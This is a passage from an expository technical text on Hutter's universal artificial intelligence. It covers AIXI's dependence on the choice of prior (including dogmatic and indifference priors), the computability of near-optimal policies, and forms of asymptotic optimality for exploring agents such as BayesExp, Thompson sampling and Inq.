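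The proof relies on environments in which a single action permanently determines all future rewards. A class without traps contains no such environments, so the test may still rule out some policies there.

### Weighted comparisons

Since a comparison without trade rejects nothing, the environments need weights. Hutter calls a policy $\pi$ balanced Pareto optimal if, for every other policy $\pi'$,

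$$\sum_\nu w_\nu \big[V^\pi_\nu(h_1) - V^{\pi'}_\nu(h_1)\big] \ge 0$$

A rival policy may do better in some environments, but its weighted gains cannot exceed its weighted losses. Suppose it loses 0.01 in an environment with weight 0.5 and does worse nowhere else. Its gain in an environment with weight 0.01 is then at most $0.5 \times 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.5$. A small loss in a likely environment can therefore offset a large gain in an unlikely one.

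Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence on the same lines. They understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and score a policy by its weighted value:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu(h_1)$$

The right-hand side is $V^\pi_\xi(h_1)$, so a policy has the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence exactly if it has the highest starting value in the mixture. The sum in the definition of balanced Pareto optimality equals $V^\pi_\xi(h_1) - V^{\pi'}_\xi(h_1)$. This is never negative exactly if, again, no policy has a higher starting value in the mixture than $\pi$. Balanced Pareto optimality, maximal intelligence and Bayes optimality at the start are therefore one criterion under three names. (Leike's definition of Bayes optimality covers every history, including those that the policy's own actions rule out. The other two place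 no demands there.)

AIXI, the agent in Hutter's theory of universal artificial intelligence, is the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over a very broad class of environments. This class contains all computable environments, along with some whose programs may at some point stop producing output. The weight of an environment $\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments get more weight. In a broader sense, a mixture is universal if it gives every environment in this class a positive weight.

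No policy scores exactly 0 or 1 on a universal mixture, because the class includes one environment that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0, whatever the agent does. A policy that minimises reward gets the lowest score. Getting the lowest score is as hard as getting the highest, because replacing each reward $r$ with $1-r$ turns one task into the other.

### A mixture with weights 0.999 and 0.001

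A single environment can dominate the score. Let $\nu$ be an environment in which taking $\alpha$ first leads to heaven and taking any other action first leads to hell, and let $\xi$ be any universal mixture. *Bad Universal Priors* combines them:

$$\xi' = 0.999\,\nu + 0.001\,\xi$$

This is again a universal mixture, because every environment keeps at least a thousandth of its old weight. A policy that takes $\alpha$ first scores above 0.999, and a deterministic policy that takes any other action first scores below 0.001. (Between two actions, a fair coin scores about 0.5. Leike restricts the gap in scores to deterministic policies for this reason.)

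Suppose that AIXI with the original mixture $\xi$ takes some other action first. It is the most intelligent agent possible when measured with $\xi$. When measured with $\xi'$, it scores below 0.001, while a program that takes $\alpha$ once and then repeats one fixed action forever scores above 0.999. Whatever AIXI's first action is, someone can choose $\nu$ so that this action leads to hell.

The two priors are close in terms of program length. A weight of 0.001 corresponds to about 10 extra bits, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$. A suitable new machine can therefore run any program for the old one with about 10 bits added.

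For prediction, such a difference hardly matters. As *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains, the probabilities that two universal machines assign to a string differ by at most a constant factor, and the theory relies only on results that hold for every such machine. Data can overcome a factor of 1,000, so a predictor that starts with the wrong prior makes some extra mistakes and then recovers. But an agent may have only one chance to choose between heaven and hell, and if the factor of 1,000 decides that choice, later data can't undo it.

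### Priors that make an agent indifferent or dogmatic

*Bad Universal Priors* constructs two more priors whose harmful effects last much longer than a single rigged first step.

The *indifference prior* is for an agent with a finite lifetime, which counts only the rewards of the first $m$ steps. With two actions, 0 and 1, a new machine first reads $m$ random bits. It then runs an ordinary environment program, but at each step $t$ up to $m$ it swaps the agent's action if the $t$-th random bit is 1. The program thus receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, whichever action the agent chose. The agent may work out from its rewards which past actions were swapped, but this doesn't help it because each later step has its own random bit. Nothing it does affects the probabilities of its first $m$ rewards, so all policies have the same value and are Bayes-optimal. The heaven and hell pair with weights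 of 1/2 each is a small example of this, since either action is worth 1/2.

For more than two actions, the machine can shift them cyclically instead of swapping them. Under geometric discounting the lifetime is infinite, but the construction still works approximately. With $m = 44$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, all policies have the same expected reward over the first 44 steps, so their values in the mixture differ by less than 0.01.

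The *dogmatic prior* makes the agent follow a policy of someone else's choosing. It works for any computable deterministic policy $\pi$ and any threshold $\varepsilon > 0$. In the version in Leike's thesis, the construction takes three steps:

1. For each environment $\nu$, define a twin that behaves exactly like $\nu$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. From the first deviation on, the twin gives reward 0 forever.
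2. Let $\rho$ be the mixture of all the twins, each with the weight of its original in $\xi$.
3. Set $\xi' = (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho + \varepsilon\,\xi$.

While the agent follows $\pi$, each environment and its twin produce the same observations and rewards with the same probabilities. No experience favours one over the other, so $\rho$ keeps its share of $1-\varepsilon$ however long the agent lives. Take any history $h$ at which the agent has so far followed $\pi$ and $V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon$. If the agent continues with $\pi$, it expects $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, which is more than ε. If it deviates, it expects

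$$(1-\varepsilon) \times 0 + \varepsilon \times (\text{at most } 1) \le \varepsilon$$

So the action of $\pi$ is the only Bayes-optimal one.

Let $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and suppose a bandit has one arm that always gives a reward of 0.1 and another that always gives 1. Let $\pi$ always pull the worse arm. As long as the agent expects more than 0.01 from that arm, it never tries the other. Its value gap is 0.9 at every step, although the real environment contains no hell. In Leike's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing gets half of them right.

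Such an agent still learns the true value of its own policy but never learns the value of the alternatives, because it never tries them. Universal priors in general make an agent explore too little, so AIXI does not become optimal over time in every computable environment.

The two constructions also show how badly an AIXI with one prior can score under another. A computable policy can use a table to copy the actions of the policy that minimises the score under $\xi$ for all histories of the first 44 steps, then repeat one action afterwards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this agreement over 44 steps keeps its score within 0.01 of the minimum. Only finitely many histories are that short, and the policy's expected future reward is positive at each of them, so one can set the threshold of a dogmatic prior below all these values. AIXI with that prior copies the computable policy for 44 steps and scores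 within 0.02 of the minimum under $\xi$. A longer table can make this margin arbitrarily small.

Conversely, every computable policy comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score under its own dogmatic prior. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

### Is dependence on the prior a defect?

Hutter (2002) interprets the weights as degrees of belief, so a prior is supposed to be subjective. An agent that is 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell is right, by its own beliefs, to obey. This reply is coherent, but it means that Bayes optimality shows only that an agent acts well given its beliefs. It cannot rank two agents with different priors, as a universal measure of intelligence was meant to do.

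Defenders of subjective priors usually add that evidence eventually brings agents with different priors into agreement. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) records this as a standard response for sequence prediction, where the data arrive whatever the predictor believes. But an agent's data depend on its actions, and an agent with a dogmatic prior avoids the observations that would correct it. The convergence argument does hold for some narrower classes. A mixture of ergodic MDPs contains no twin environments with a permanent hell, and Leike notes that the Bayes-optimal policy there becomes optimal if the effective horizon grows without limit.

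Another defence is that nobody would choose a computer with a built-in hell for disobedience, so a "natural" universal machine may give reasonable weights. But it is hard to define "natural" without assuming the answer. One proposal is to accept only machines that can run programs for a trusted reference machine with few extra bits. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, this excludes the indifference prior, which needs 1,000 extra bits, but not a dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, which needs only about 7. One could also require that the reference machine can run the suspect machine's programs with few extra bits. Those bits include a program for $\pi$, but a dogmatic prior could still pass if $\pi$ is a simple policy such as "always pull the first arm". Both requirements also presuppose that the reference machine is natural.

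*Bad Universal Priors* reports Markus Müller's (2010) attempt to do without a reference machine. Müller considered a random process that moves from one universal machine to another, with probabilities that depend on how many bits the translation takes. Each machine's weight would have been the long-run share of time the process spent on it, but Müller found that the process has no stationary distribution. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that if some subclass of universal machines is well suited to induction, that subclass cannot allow arbitrary weights for machines or mixtures. This constraint excludes free reweighting of the 0.999 kind, but it does not determine which weights are right.

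The preference for simplicity is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as its justification.

The most general defence comes from axioms of rational choice. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, consider contracts that pay or cost certain amounts depending on the outcome of an event. A rational agent has to meet four conditions:

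- It has a verdict on every contract.
- It accepts a contract exactly if it would reject the reverse contract, with gains and losses exchanged.
- It accepts sums and positive multiples of contracts that it accepts.
- It accepts any contract that cannot lose, and never one that is certain to lose.

From these conditions it follows that the agent acts as if it had probabilities for the outcomes and accepted contracts with a positive expected payoff. Geometrically, a plane through the origin separates the contracts it accepts from those it rejects, and the probabilities are the coefficients of that plane. A policy can be treated as a contract that pays $V^\pi_\nu(h_1)$ if the environment turns out to be $\nu$. A rational agent then chooses a policy that maximises $\sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu(h_1)$, as AIXI does. (For infinitely many environments the result needs a further continuity condition.)

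The axioms do exclude some rivals, such as an agent that judges every choice by its worst case. This agent breaks the second condition because it refuses both a bet that gains 1 in $\mu_1$ and loses 1 in $\mu_2$ and the reverse bet. One can question that condition, since declining both sides of a bet is a common response to ignorance. Sunehag and Hutter themselves say that an agent with a single task may get by without probabilities, because it never has to judge the other contracts.

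The axioms determine only the form of the criterion. They leave the weights open, and even a dogmatic prior satisfies every condition. The weights also depend on how one measures success. Sunehag and Hutter show that maximising expected value with weights $w_\nu$ leads to the same initial choice as maximising the expected *share* of the optimal value with weights proportional to $w_\nu V^*_\nu(h_1)$. If the optimal value is 1 in one environment and 0.1 in another, equal weights on value correspond to weights of about 0.91 and 0.09 on shares.

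### AIXI as a standard in 2025 and 2026

Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that no optimality result for it is both nontrivial and independent of the prior. Recent papers still use AIXI as a reference point, usually stating the prior. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the Bayes-optimal agent for a given prior and develops an alternative that predicts its future returns directly instead of modelling the environment. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) uses AIXI as the model of Bayes-optimal action in an unknown computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "theoretical gold standard" for a single agent because its environment class is so broad, but cites the dogmatic prior as a notable problem.

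*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter (2026), makes the most ambitious use of AIXI. It places AIXI at the upper end of a continuous scale of machine intelligence, above any superintelligence that anyone could build. The report acknowledges that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but claims that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. This is Bayes optimality at the start of interaction, and it holds for every choice of universal machine, including the bad ones.

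Two further arguments in the report are weaker. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI balances exploration and exploitation automatically, because it explores when it expects the information to pay off. But with a dogmatic prior, it may expect that exploring will never pay off. They also note that many consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, since translating programs between machines adds only a constant length. They concede that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training approximate universal agents on as much data from relevant sources as possible. The 0.999 mixture shows that the choice matters in theory too, since a constant of 10 bits decides nearly the whole score there. Training on real data would be a sensible way to choose a prior, but the resulting standard would depend on the data.

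### What a tolerance of ε changes for computation

Even with an agreed prior, no program can carry out AIXI's policy exactly. Leike proves this for every universal machine. If some program did compute AIXI's actions, there would also be a computable environment $\mu$ that gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI does, and reward 1 forever after the first deviation. Because $\mu$ is computable, it would have positive weight $w_\mu$ in the mixture.

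In $\mu$, AIXI receives reward 0 at every step. Since a Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy, the value AIXI expects falls towards 0 and eventually drops below $w_\mu$. But $\mu$ has predicted every reward correctly, so its weight is still at least $w_\mu$, and deviating therefore has an expected value of at least $w_\mu$. AIXI would then deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it was following its own policy.

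The values of actions in AIXI's mixture are still *limit computable*, which is a weaker property. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has done so. A computer can estimate the action values by running more and more environment programs for longer and longer, and its estimates converge to the true values. We can never tell how far off the estimates are, because a program that has produced no output so far may still produce some.

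Converging estimates do not always lead to a settled choice. If two actions are worth exactly 0.5 each, the estimates can change order forever, and with them the action that looks best. A tolerance removes this problem. Suppose the program switches to another action only if its estimated value is higher by more than some $\delta > 0$. Once the estimates are close to their limits, each switch brings a real improvement of at least $\delta/2$, so there can be only finitely many switches. The final action loses at most $\delta$. By the lemma that turns losses per action into value gaps, the policy's gap is then at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ at every history. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a $\delta$ of 0.001 is enough. In this sense ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable for any $\varepsilon > 0$, provided that the prior's weights can themselves be approximated from below. (Leike's proof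 sets the loss per action at ε itself. This gives a gap of up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but since ε can be any positive number the result stands.)

Leike's results for other environments follow the same pattern:

| Optimal in | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| a known computable environment | limit computable | computable |
| a known environment that may stop producing output | in some cases not limit computable | limit computable |
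| AIXI's mixture | not computable | limit computable, and for some machines not computable |

In a known computable environment, a program can stop calculating at the effective horizon with an error of known size, so only exact ties between actions are a problem. For the second row, Leike constructs an environment in which two actions tie exactly if infinitely many conditions all hold, and no sequence of guesses can settle that in every case. The thesis abstract also states that exact AIXI is not limit computable, but the lower bounds in the relevant chapter establish only that it is not computable.

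Allowing a tolerance does not make AIXI computable for every machine. Leike describes a machine for which any policy with a gap of at most 1/9 would solve the halting problem, which means deciding for every program whether it ever stops. After a signal that encodes a number $n$, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the $n$-th program stops, and otherwise the environment eventually ends. No algorithm can choose correctly for every $n$.

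Some problems also have no solution unless the criterion allows a tolerance, as in the earlier bandit with infinitely many arms. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to general utility functions, and gives a utility function that has no optimal policy because taking a certain action one step later is always better.

Limit computability is a modest guarantee, since the current guess may be far from optimal at any given moment. Hutter designed a version called AIXItl that always answers within a fixed time. It searches for policies with a proof that their value estimates are not too high, and follows the one with the highest estimate. Leike shows that a bad choice of machine can make this version fail too. The machine runs every program as usual, but also searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, and would output an impossible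 value of 2 if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens and the machine behaves like the original. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so a proof system based on it cannot verify any policy's estimate, and AIXItl has no policy to follow. Programs for the original machine need no extra bits to run on this one, so a limit on translation length in that direction would not exclude it.

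## Can an agent that starts out ignorant become near-optimal in the end?

No single policy is near-optimal from the first step in both the heaven and hell environments. But from the second step on, every policy has a value gap of zero in both, because the agent's actions no longer matter. This suggests a weaker requirement, that a single policy's gap should shrink to zero as the agent learns, in every environment of a class. Whether any agent can meet this requirement depends on how it explores and how far ahead it looks.

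### Four kinds of asymptotic optimality

Let $g_t$ be the value gap of a policy $\pi$ just before step $t$, on a history that $\pi$ itself produces in the environment $\mu$. The policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if $g_t$ tends to zero in every environment of the class. Since $g_t$ is random, "tends to zero" can mean several things, and Leike lists four:

| Kind | Condition for every environment in the class |
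|---|---|
| strong | $g_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |
| in mean | $\mathbb{E}[g_t] \to 0$ |
| in probability | $P(g_t > \varepsilon) \to 0$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$ |
| weak | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t \to 0$ with probability 1 |

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the earlier asymptotic condition to hold with $\varepsilon = 0$ in every environment of the class, and weak asymptotic optimality requires the same of the average condition. If a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is allowed, a policy is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal if it belongs to $\Pi^\infty_\varepsilon(\mu)$ for every environment $\mu$ in the class.

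Strong optimality implies the other three. Optimality in mean and in probability are the same thing, because gaps lie between 0 and 1 and therefore

$$\varepsilon\, P(g_t > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[g_t] \;\le\; \varepsilon + P(g_t > \varepsilon)$$

Neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other. In the two-armed bandit, the policy that pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean, because its gap at each of those steps is certain to be at least $1-\gamma$.

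For the converse, let a policy divide time into blocks, with block $k$ running from step $2^k$ to step $2^{k+1}-1$. At the start of block $k$, it commits to the bad arm for the whole block with probability $1/k$, and otherwise to the good arm. The chance of being in a bad block is 1/19 at step one million and falls to zero over time, so the policy is optimal in mean. But the sum of $1/k$ is infinite, so infinitely many blocks are bad with probability 1. Each bad block is longer than all earlier blocks combined, so the average gap at its end is close to 1/2 or more.

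### Why deterministic agents fail

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount. The proof uses only two environments. In the first, "up" always gives reward 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that is about to choose "down" three times in a row has a value at least $(1-0.9^3)/2 \approx 0.136$ below the optimum. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can therefore never do this after some step $T$.

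The second environment is identical up to step $T$. After that, the third down in an unbroken run gives a reward of 1, and so does every later down. The policy never makes a run that long, so it gets the same rewards as before, never more than 1/2. A policy that always takes down has a value of at least $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The gap is therefore at least 0.31 at every step after $T$.

*A Model-Free Universal AI*, by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee, cites this theorem as ruling out strong asymptotic ε-optimality for every ε below 1/4, but the proof does not quite show this. A policy with a tolerance of 0.2 may take three downs in a row arbitrarily often, and would then discover the reward. For general discounts, the construction covers only ε below 1/8.

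The claim is still true, and a small change to the environments gives a stronger result. Suppose the agent starts at home, where up pays 1/2 and down sends it on a trip of 44 steps without reward before it returns home. In a variant, from step $T$ on, down instead pays 1 and the agent stays at home. If a deterministic policy chooses down infinitely often in the original environment, its gap just before each trip is at least $(1-0.9^{44})/2 \approx 0.495$. If it chooses down only finitely often, then in a variant with $T$ later than the last time, it keeps choosing up and has a gap of 1/2 forever. Longer trips bring the first bound arbitrarily close to 1/2, so no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 1/2.

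A random policy can avoid this dilemma by choosing down with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ until it finds that down pays 1. In the original environment it makes infinitely many trips, but before each trip the chance of going is tiny, so the expected loss is too. Once the trip has begun, no policy could do better, so the gap is also small then.

### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. In any class that contains all computable environments, every Bayes-optimal policy has some environment in which its gap is exactly 1/2 at every step from some point on, so no such policy is asymptotically optimal in mean or even weakly asymptotically optimal.

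The proof, as Leike presents it, uses trips that grow longer over time. Up pays 1/2, and a trip that begins at step $t$ lasts until the remaining discounted reward weighs at most $1/t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this takes 44 steps at $t = 100$ and 66 steps at $t = 1000$. Call this environment $\mu$ and its prior weight $w_\mu$, and suppose that the Bayes-optimal agent makes infinitely many trips:

1. At the start of each trip, the agent's true value is at most $1/t$.
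2. A Bayesian agent learns the value of its own policy, so the value it expects at these moments also falls towards 0.
3. Because $\mu$ is deterministic and has predicted everything correctly, its weight is still at least $w_\mu$. Staying at home is worth 1/2 in $\mu$, so the agent must expect at least $w_\mu/2$.

The last two points contradict each other once the expected value is below $w_\mu/2$, so the agent makes a last trip at some step and then stays at home. In the environment that matches $\mu$ up to that point but gives reward 1 for down afterwards, the agent gets 1/2 per step when it could get 1.

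Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". The agent acts rationally given its beliefs, since it expects another trip to lose more reward than it would gain. The dogmatic prior makes an agent stop exploring from the start, but this result holds for every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments.

### When Bayes succeeds

Hutter's self-optimizing theorem gives a condition under which the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ becomes optimal in the limit. Suppose a policy $\pi$ produces the history in the true environment $\mu$. Suppose also that there are policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ such that, for every environment $\nu$ in the class, the gap of $\pi_t$ in $\nu$ at step $t$ of this history tends to zero. Then the gap of $\pi_\xi$ in $\mu$ tends to zero along the same history, with probability 1.

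For the proof, let $w(\nu \mid h)$ be the weight of $\nu$ after history $h$. Then

$$w(\mu \mid h)\big[V^*_\mu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu\big] \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\big[V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu\big] \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\big[V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_t}_\nu\big]$$

with all values taken at $h$. The first inequality holds because no gap is negative, and the second because $\pi_\xi$ has the highest weighted value of all policies. The right-hand side tends to zero by assumption. The weight of the true environment stays above some positive number with probability 1, so the gap of $\pi_\xi$ in $\mu$ must tend to zero.

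Leike calls the theorem a source of great confusion, because Hutter's statement of it does not make explicit which policy produces the history. A policy that explores well is typically near-optimal on its own history. The theorem then shows that a Bayesian agent would be near-optimal if it took over from that policy, but not that the agent would become near-optimal by itself.

For the agent to succeed on its own history, the policies $\pi_t$ have to do well after any history. This is possible in finite ergodic MDPs if the effective horizon grows without limit, because $\pi_t$ can ignore everything before step $t$ and explore from scratch. Exploring such an MDP to a given accuracy takes a fixed number of steps, say 1,000, which is a negligible part of a million-step horizon. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the effective horizon is only 44 steps, too short for this exploration. The condition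 then fails, and a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on a bad policy even in these MDPs.

### How long and how often an agent must explore

In a broad class of environments, a reward may become available at any time, and finding it may take many consecutive steps. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep exploring forever, for a whole effective horizon at a time. Taking single random actions at a falling rate is not enough. For example, an agent that explores independently at each step with probability $1/t$ explores infinitely often, but the expected number of times it explores twice in a row is $\sum \frac{1}{t(t+1)} = 1$. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that such simple exploration is asymptotically optimal only in a much more restricted set of environments.

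If the horizon grows in proportion to time, exploring for a whole horizon loses too much reward. Lattimore and Hutter give the reward at step $k$ the weight $1/(k(k+1))$, so that at step $t$ half of the remaining weight lies beyond step $2t$. In their example environment, the action up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4, but in a variant the agent can unlock a reward of 1 by taking down at every step from some $t$ to $2t$. If an agent keeps checking for this reward, each check takes up half of all its steps so far, and its average value repeatedly falls at least 1/64 short of the optimum. If it stops checking, it has a gap of at least 1/8 in some variant. Therefore, no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal under this discount.

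A third theorem shows that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent deviates from the policy and 0 otherwise, so the policy's gap there is 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal. The same construction rules this out for any policy with computable action probabilities. With two actions, the environment can approximate these probabilities and give a reward of 1 only for an action that the policy takes with probability at most 0.51. The policy's gap is then at least 0.49 at every history.

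All the agents in the next table are therefore incomputable for the full class of computable environments, though some have computable versions for smaller classes.

| Agent | What it achieves | Environments | Condition on the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| random bursts | weak optimality | deterministic and computable | geometric |
| BayesExp | weak optimality | any countable class | horizon grows more slowly than time |
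| Thompson sampling | optimality in mean | any countable class | none |
| Inq | strong optimality | all computable | bounded horizon |
| AIQI | strong ε-optimality | those its predictors cover | geometric or steeper |

Lattimore and Hutter's agent with random bursts keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that agrees with its history. At step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. The agent moves down the list whenever an observation refutes its current model, but never past the true environment, so it eventually settles on some model. If acting on this model were bad on average, infinitely many bursts would start at moments when the optimal actions in the true environment would refute the model. Sooner or later a burst would contain exactly those actions and the agent would drop the model, which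 contradicts its having settled on it.

With natural logarithms, this exploration takes up only about a hundred of the first million steps. But bursts reach a length of 44 steps only after about $10^{19}$ steps, and even then only one burst in 18 trillion contains a given sequence of 44 binary actions. The theorem guarantees that the agent eventually finds its error, but gives no useful limit on how long that takes.

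### BayesExp

BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter designed and Leike revised, explores to gain information instead of acting at random. The information gain from a further stretch of history $h'$ measures how far it changes the agent's beliefs:

$$\text{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h h')\, \ln \frac{w(\nu \mid h h')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

If two environments are equally likely and $h'$ reveals which is the true one, the gain is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

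At each step, the agent calculates the largest information gain it can expect from any policy and compares it with a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls to zero over time. If the expected gain is larger, the agent follows the most informative policy for a whole effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with a software demonstration of such agents, points out that this rule makes the agent explore infinitely often, which a purely Bayes-optimal agent may not do.

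Leike's condition for weak optimality is that $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. The reason is that the total information gain, averaged over the prior, cannot exceed the prior's entropy $-\sum_\nu w_\nu \ln w_\nu$. Each burst up to step $t$ yields an expected information gain of more than $\varepsilon_t$, so the expected number of bursts is at most the entropy divided by $\varepsilon_t$. Each burst lasts at most $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.

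A uniform prior over 100 environments has an entropy of 4.6. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, exploration takes up at most 30 per cent of the first million steps and at most 0.06 per cent of the first $10^{12}$. Between bursts of exploration, the agent has little left to learn about any policy, so the Bayes-optimal policy is close to the truly optimal one.

### Thompson sampling

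Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and was designed for bandit problems. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapts it to general environments. The agent draws one environment $\rho$ at random according to its current beliefs, follows the optimal policy $\pi^*_\rho$ for one effective horizon, and then draws again. It explores because it sometimes draws an environment in which an unfamiliar course of action looks best, not because it calculates what it might learn.

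The agent is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. This is easiest to see when environments are deterministic. If the agent draws an environment whose optimal policy is nearly optimal in the true one, no harm is done. If it draws one that overestimates the rewards, it receives less than predicted and rules that environment out. If it draws one that underestimates them, it may learn nothing at the time, but it also sometimes draws good environments, and the higher rewards it gets then rule out the pessimistic one.

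In random environments a low reward may be bad luck, so the proof takes another route. Over time, every environment that keeps a noticeable weight $w$ comes to predict the same future as the true environment $\mu$ under the agent's own behaviour. That behaviour includes the optimal policy of each such environment, because the agent draws the environment twice in a row with probability of about $w^2$ and then follows its policy for two stretches. If the predictions of $\mu$ and $\rho$ agree closely enough for the agent's behaviour as a whole, they must therefore also agree for $\pi^*_\mu$ and for $\pi^*_\rho$. With a value error of at most $3\beta$ for each of these policies,

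$$V^*_\mu \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\mu}_\rho + 3\beta \;\le\; V^*_\rho + 3\beta \;\le\; V^{\pi^*_\rho}_\mu + 6\beta$$

So, with probability approaching 1, the agent's policy is within $6\beta$ of optimal in the true environment, where $\beta$ can be arbitrarily small.

Strong optimality fails because the agent commits itself for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the agent earns 1/2 per step at home and can walk down a corridor to a room. In one environment, the room is always locked. In each of the others, it opens after a particular step (1, 2, and so on), and staying there is better than staying at home. If the room is always locked, each failed attempt rules out only the openings up to that time, so the agent goes back to check infinitely often.

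Halfway down the corridor, the agent would do best to turn round, which has a value of 0.45 at $\gamma = 0.9$. But it has committed to going on, which has a value of at most 0.405. This gap of 0.045 occurs infinitely often, though with a probability that falls to zero. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step would give strong optimality under strong assumptions about the discount, but they have no proof. They also leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists it as weakly optimal, but the 2016 proof does not establish this.

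### A bandit on which the criteria disagree

Leike and colleagues also describe a class of bandits in which the Bayes-optimal agent looks better by one standard and Thompson sampling by another. There are $n$ possible bandits, all equally likely, with $n+1$ arms each. Arm 1 always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$. One other arm, which depends on the bandit, gives 1, and the rest give 0.

If ε is small, a Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever, because it would lose more reward searching for the best arm than it would gain from the extra ε. Pulling arm 1 loses $\varepsilon n$ over the first $n$ steps. Thompson sampling never pulls arm 1, since that arm is not optimal in any of the bandits. It tries the other arms until it finds the one that gives a reward, and loses about $n/2$ along the way. This assumes that it draws a new bandit after every pull, and it would lose more if it kept each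 draw for a whole horizon.

With $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the figures are:

| | Bayes-optimal | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| expected loss in the first 100 steps | 1 | about 50 |
| value at the start | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| value gap in the long run | 0.01 | 0 |

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal here and the Bayes-optimal agent is not, but Thompson sampling takes about 5,000 steps to catch up with the Bayes-optimal agent in total reward. Asymptotic optimality concerns the distant future, whereas an agent that discounts at 0.9 gives almost all its weight to the next few dozen steps.

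The starting value of Thompson sampling depends heavily on the class and the prior. If the class contains the Bayes mixture, as AIXI's class does, the prior can give the mixture a weight close to 1. The agent then samples the mixture nearly every time and acts like the Bayes-optimal agent, so its starting value is nearly the highest possible. It is still asymptotically optimal in mean.

### Inq

Whether any policy could be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments remained open until 2019. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give one called Inq, for "inquisitive". The agent considers expeditions of every length $m$. An $m$-step expedition is the plan for the next $m$ steps from which the agent expects the largest information gain. At each step, the agent takes the next action of the $m$-step expedition that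 began $k$ steps ago with probability

$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \times \text{expected information gain}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. There are $m$ possible values of $k$, from 0 to $m-1$, so the caps add up to $\sum_m \frac{1}{m(m+1)} = 1$. With the remaining probability, the agent takes the Bayes-optimal action.

Inq never commits to an expedition, so it can complete one of $m$ steps only by choosing that expedition again at every step. Halfway down the corridor in the Thompson sampling example, Inq would most likely turn back, so its gap there is small.

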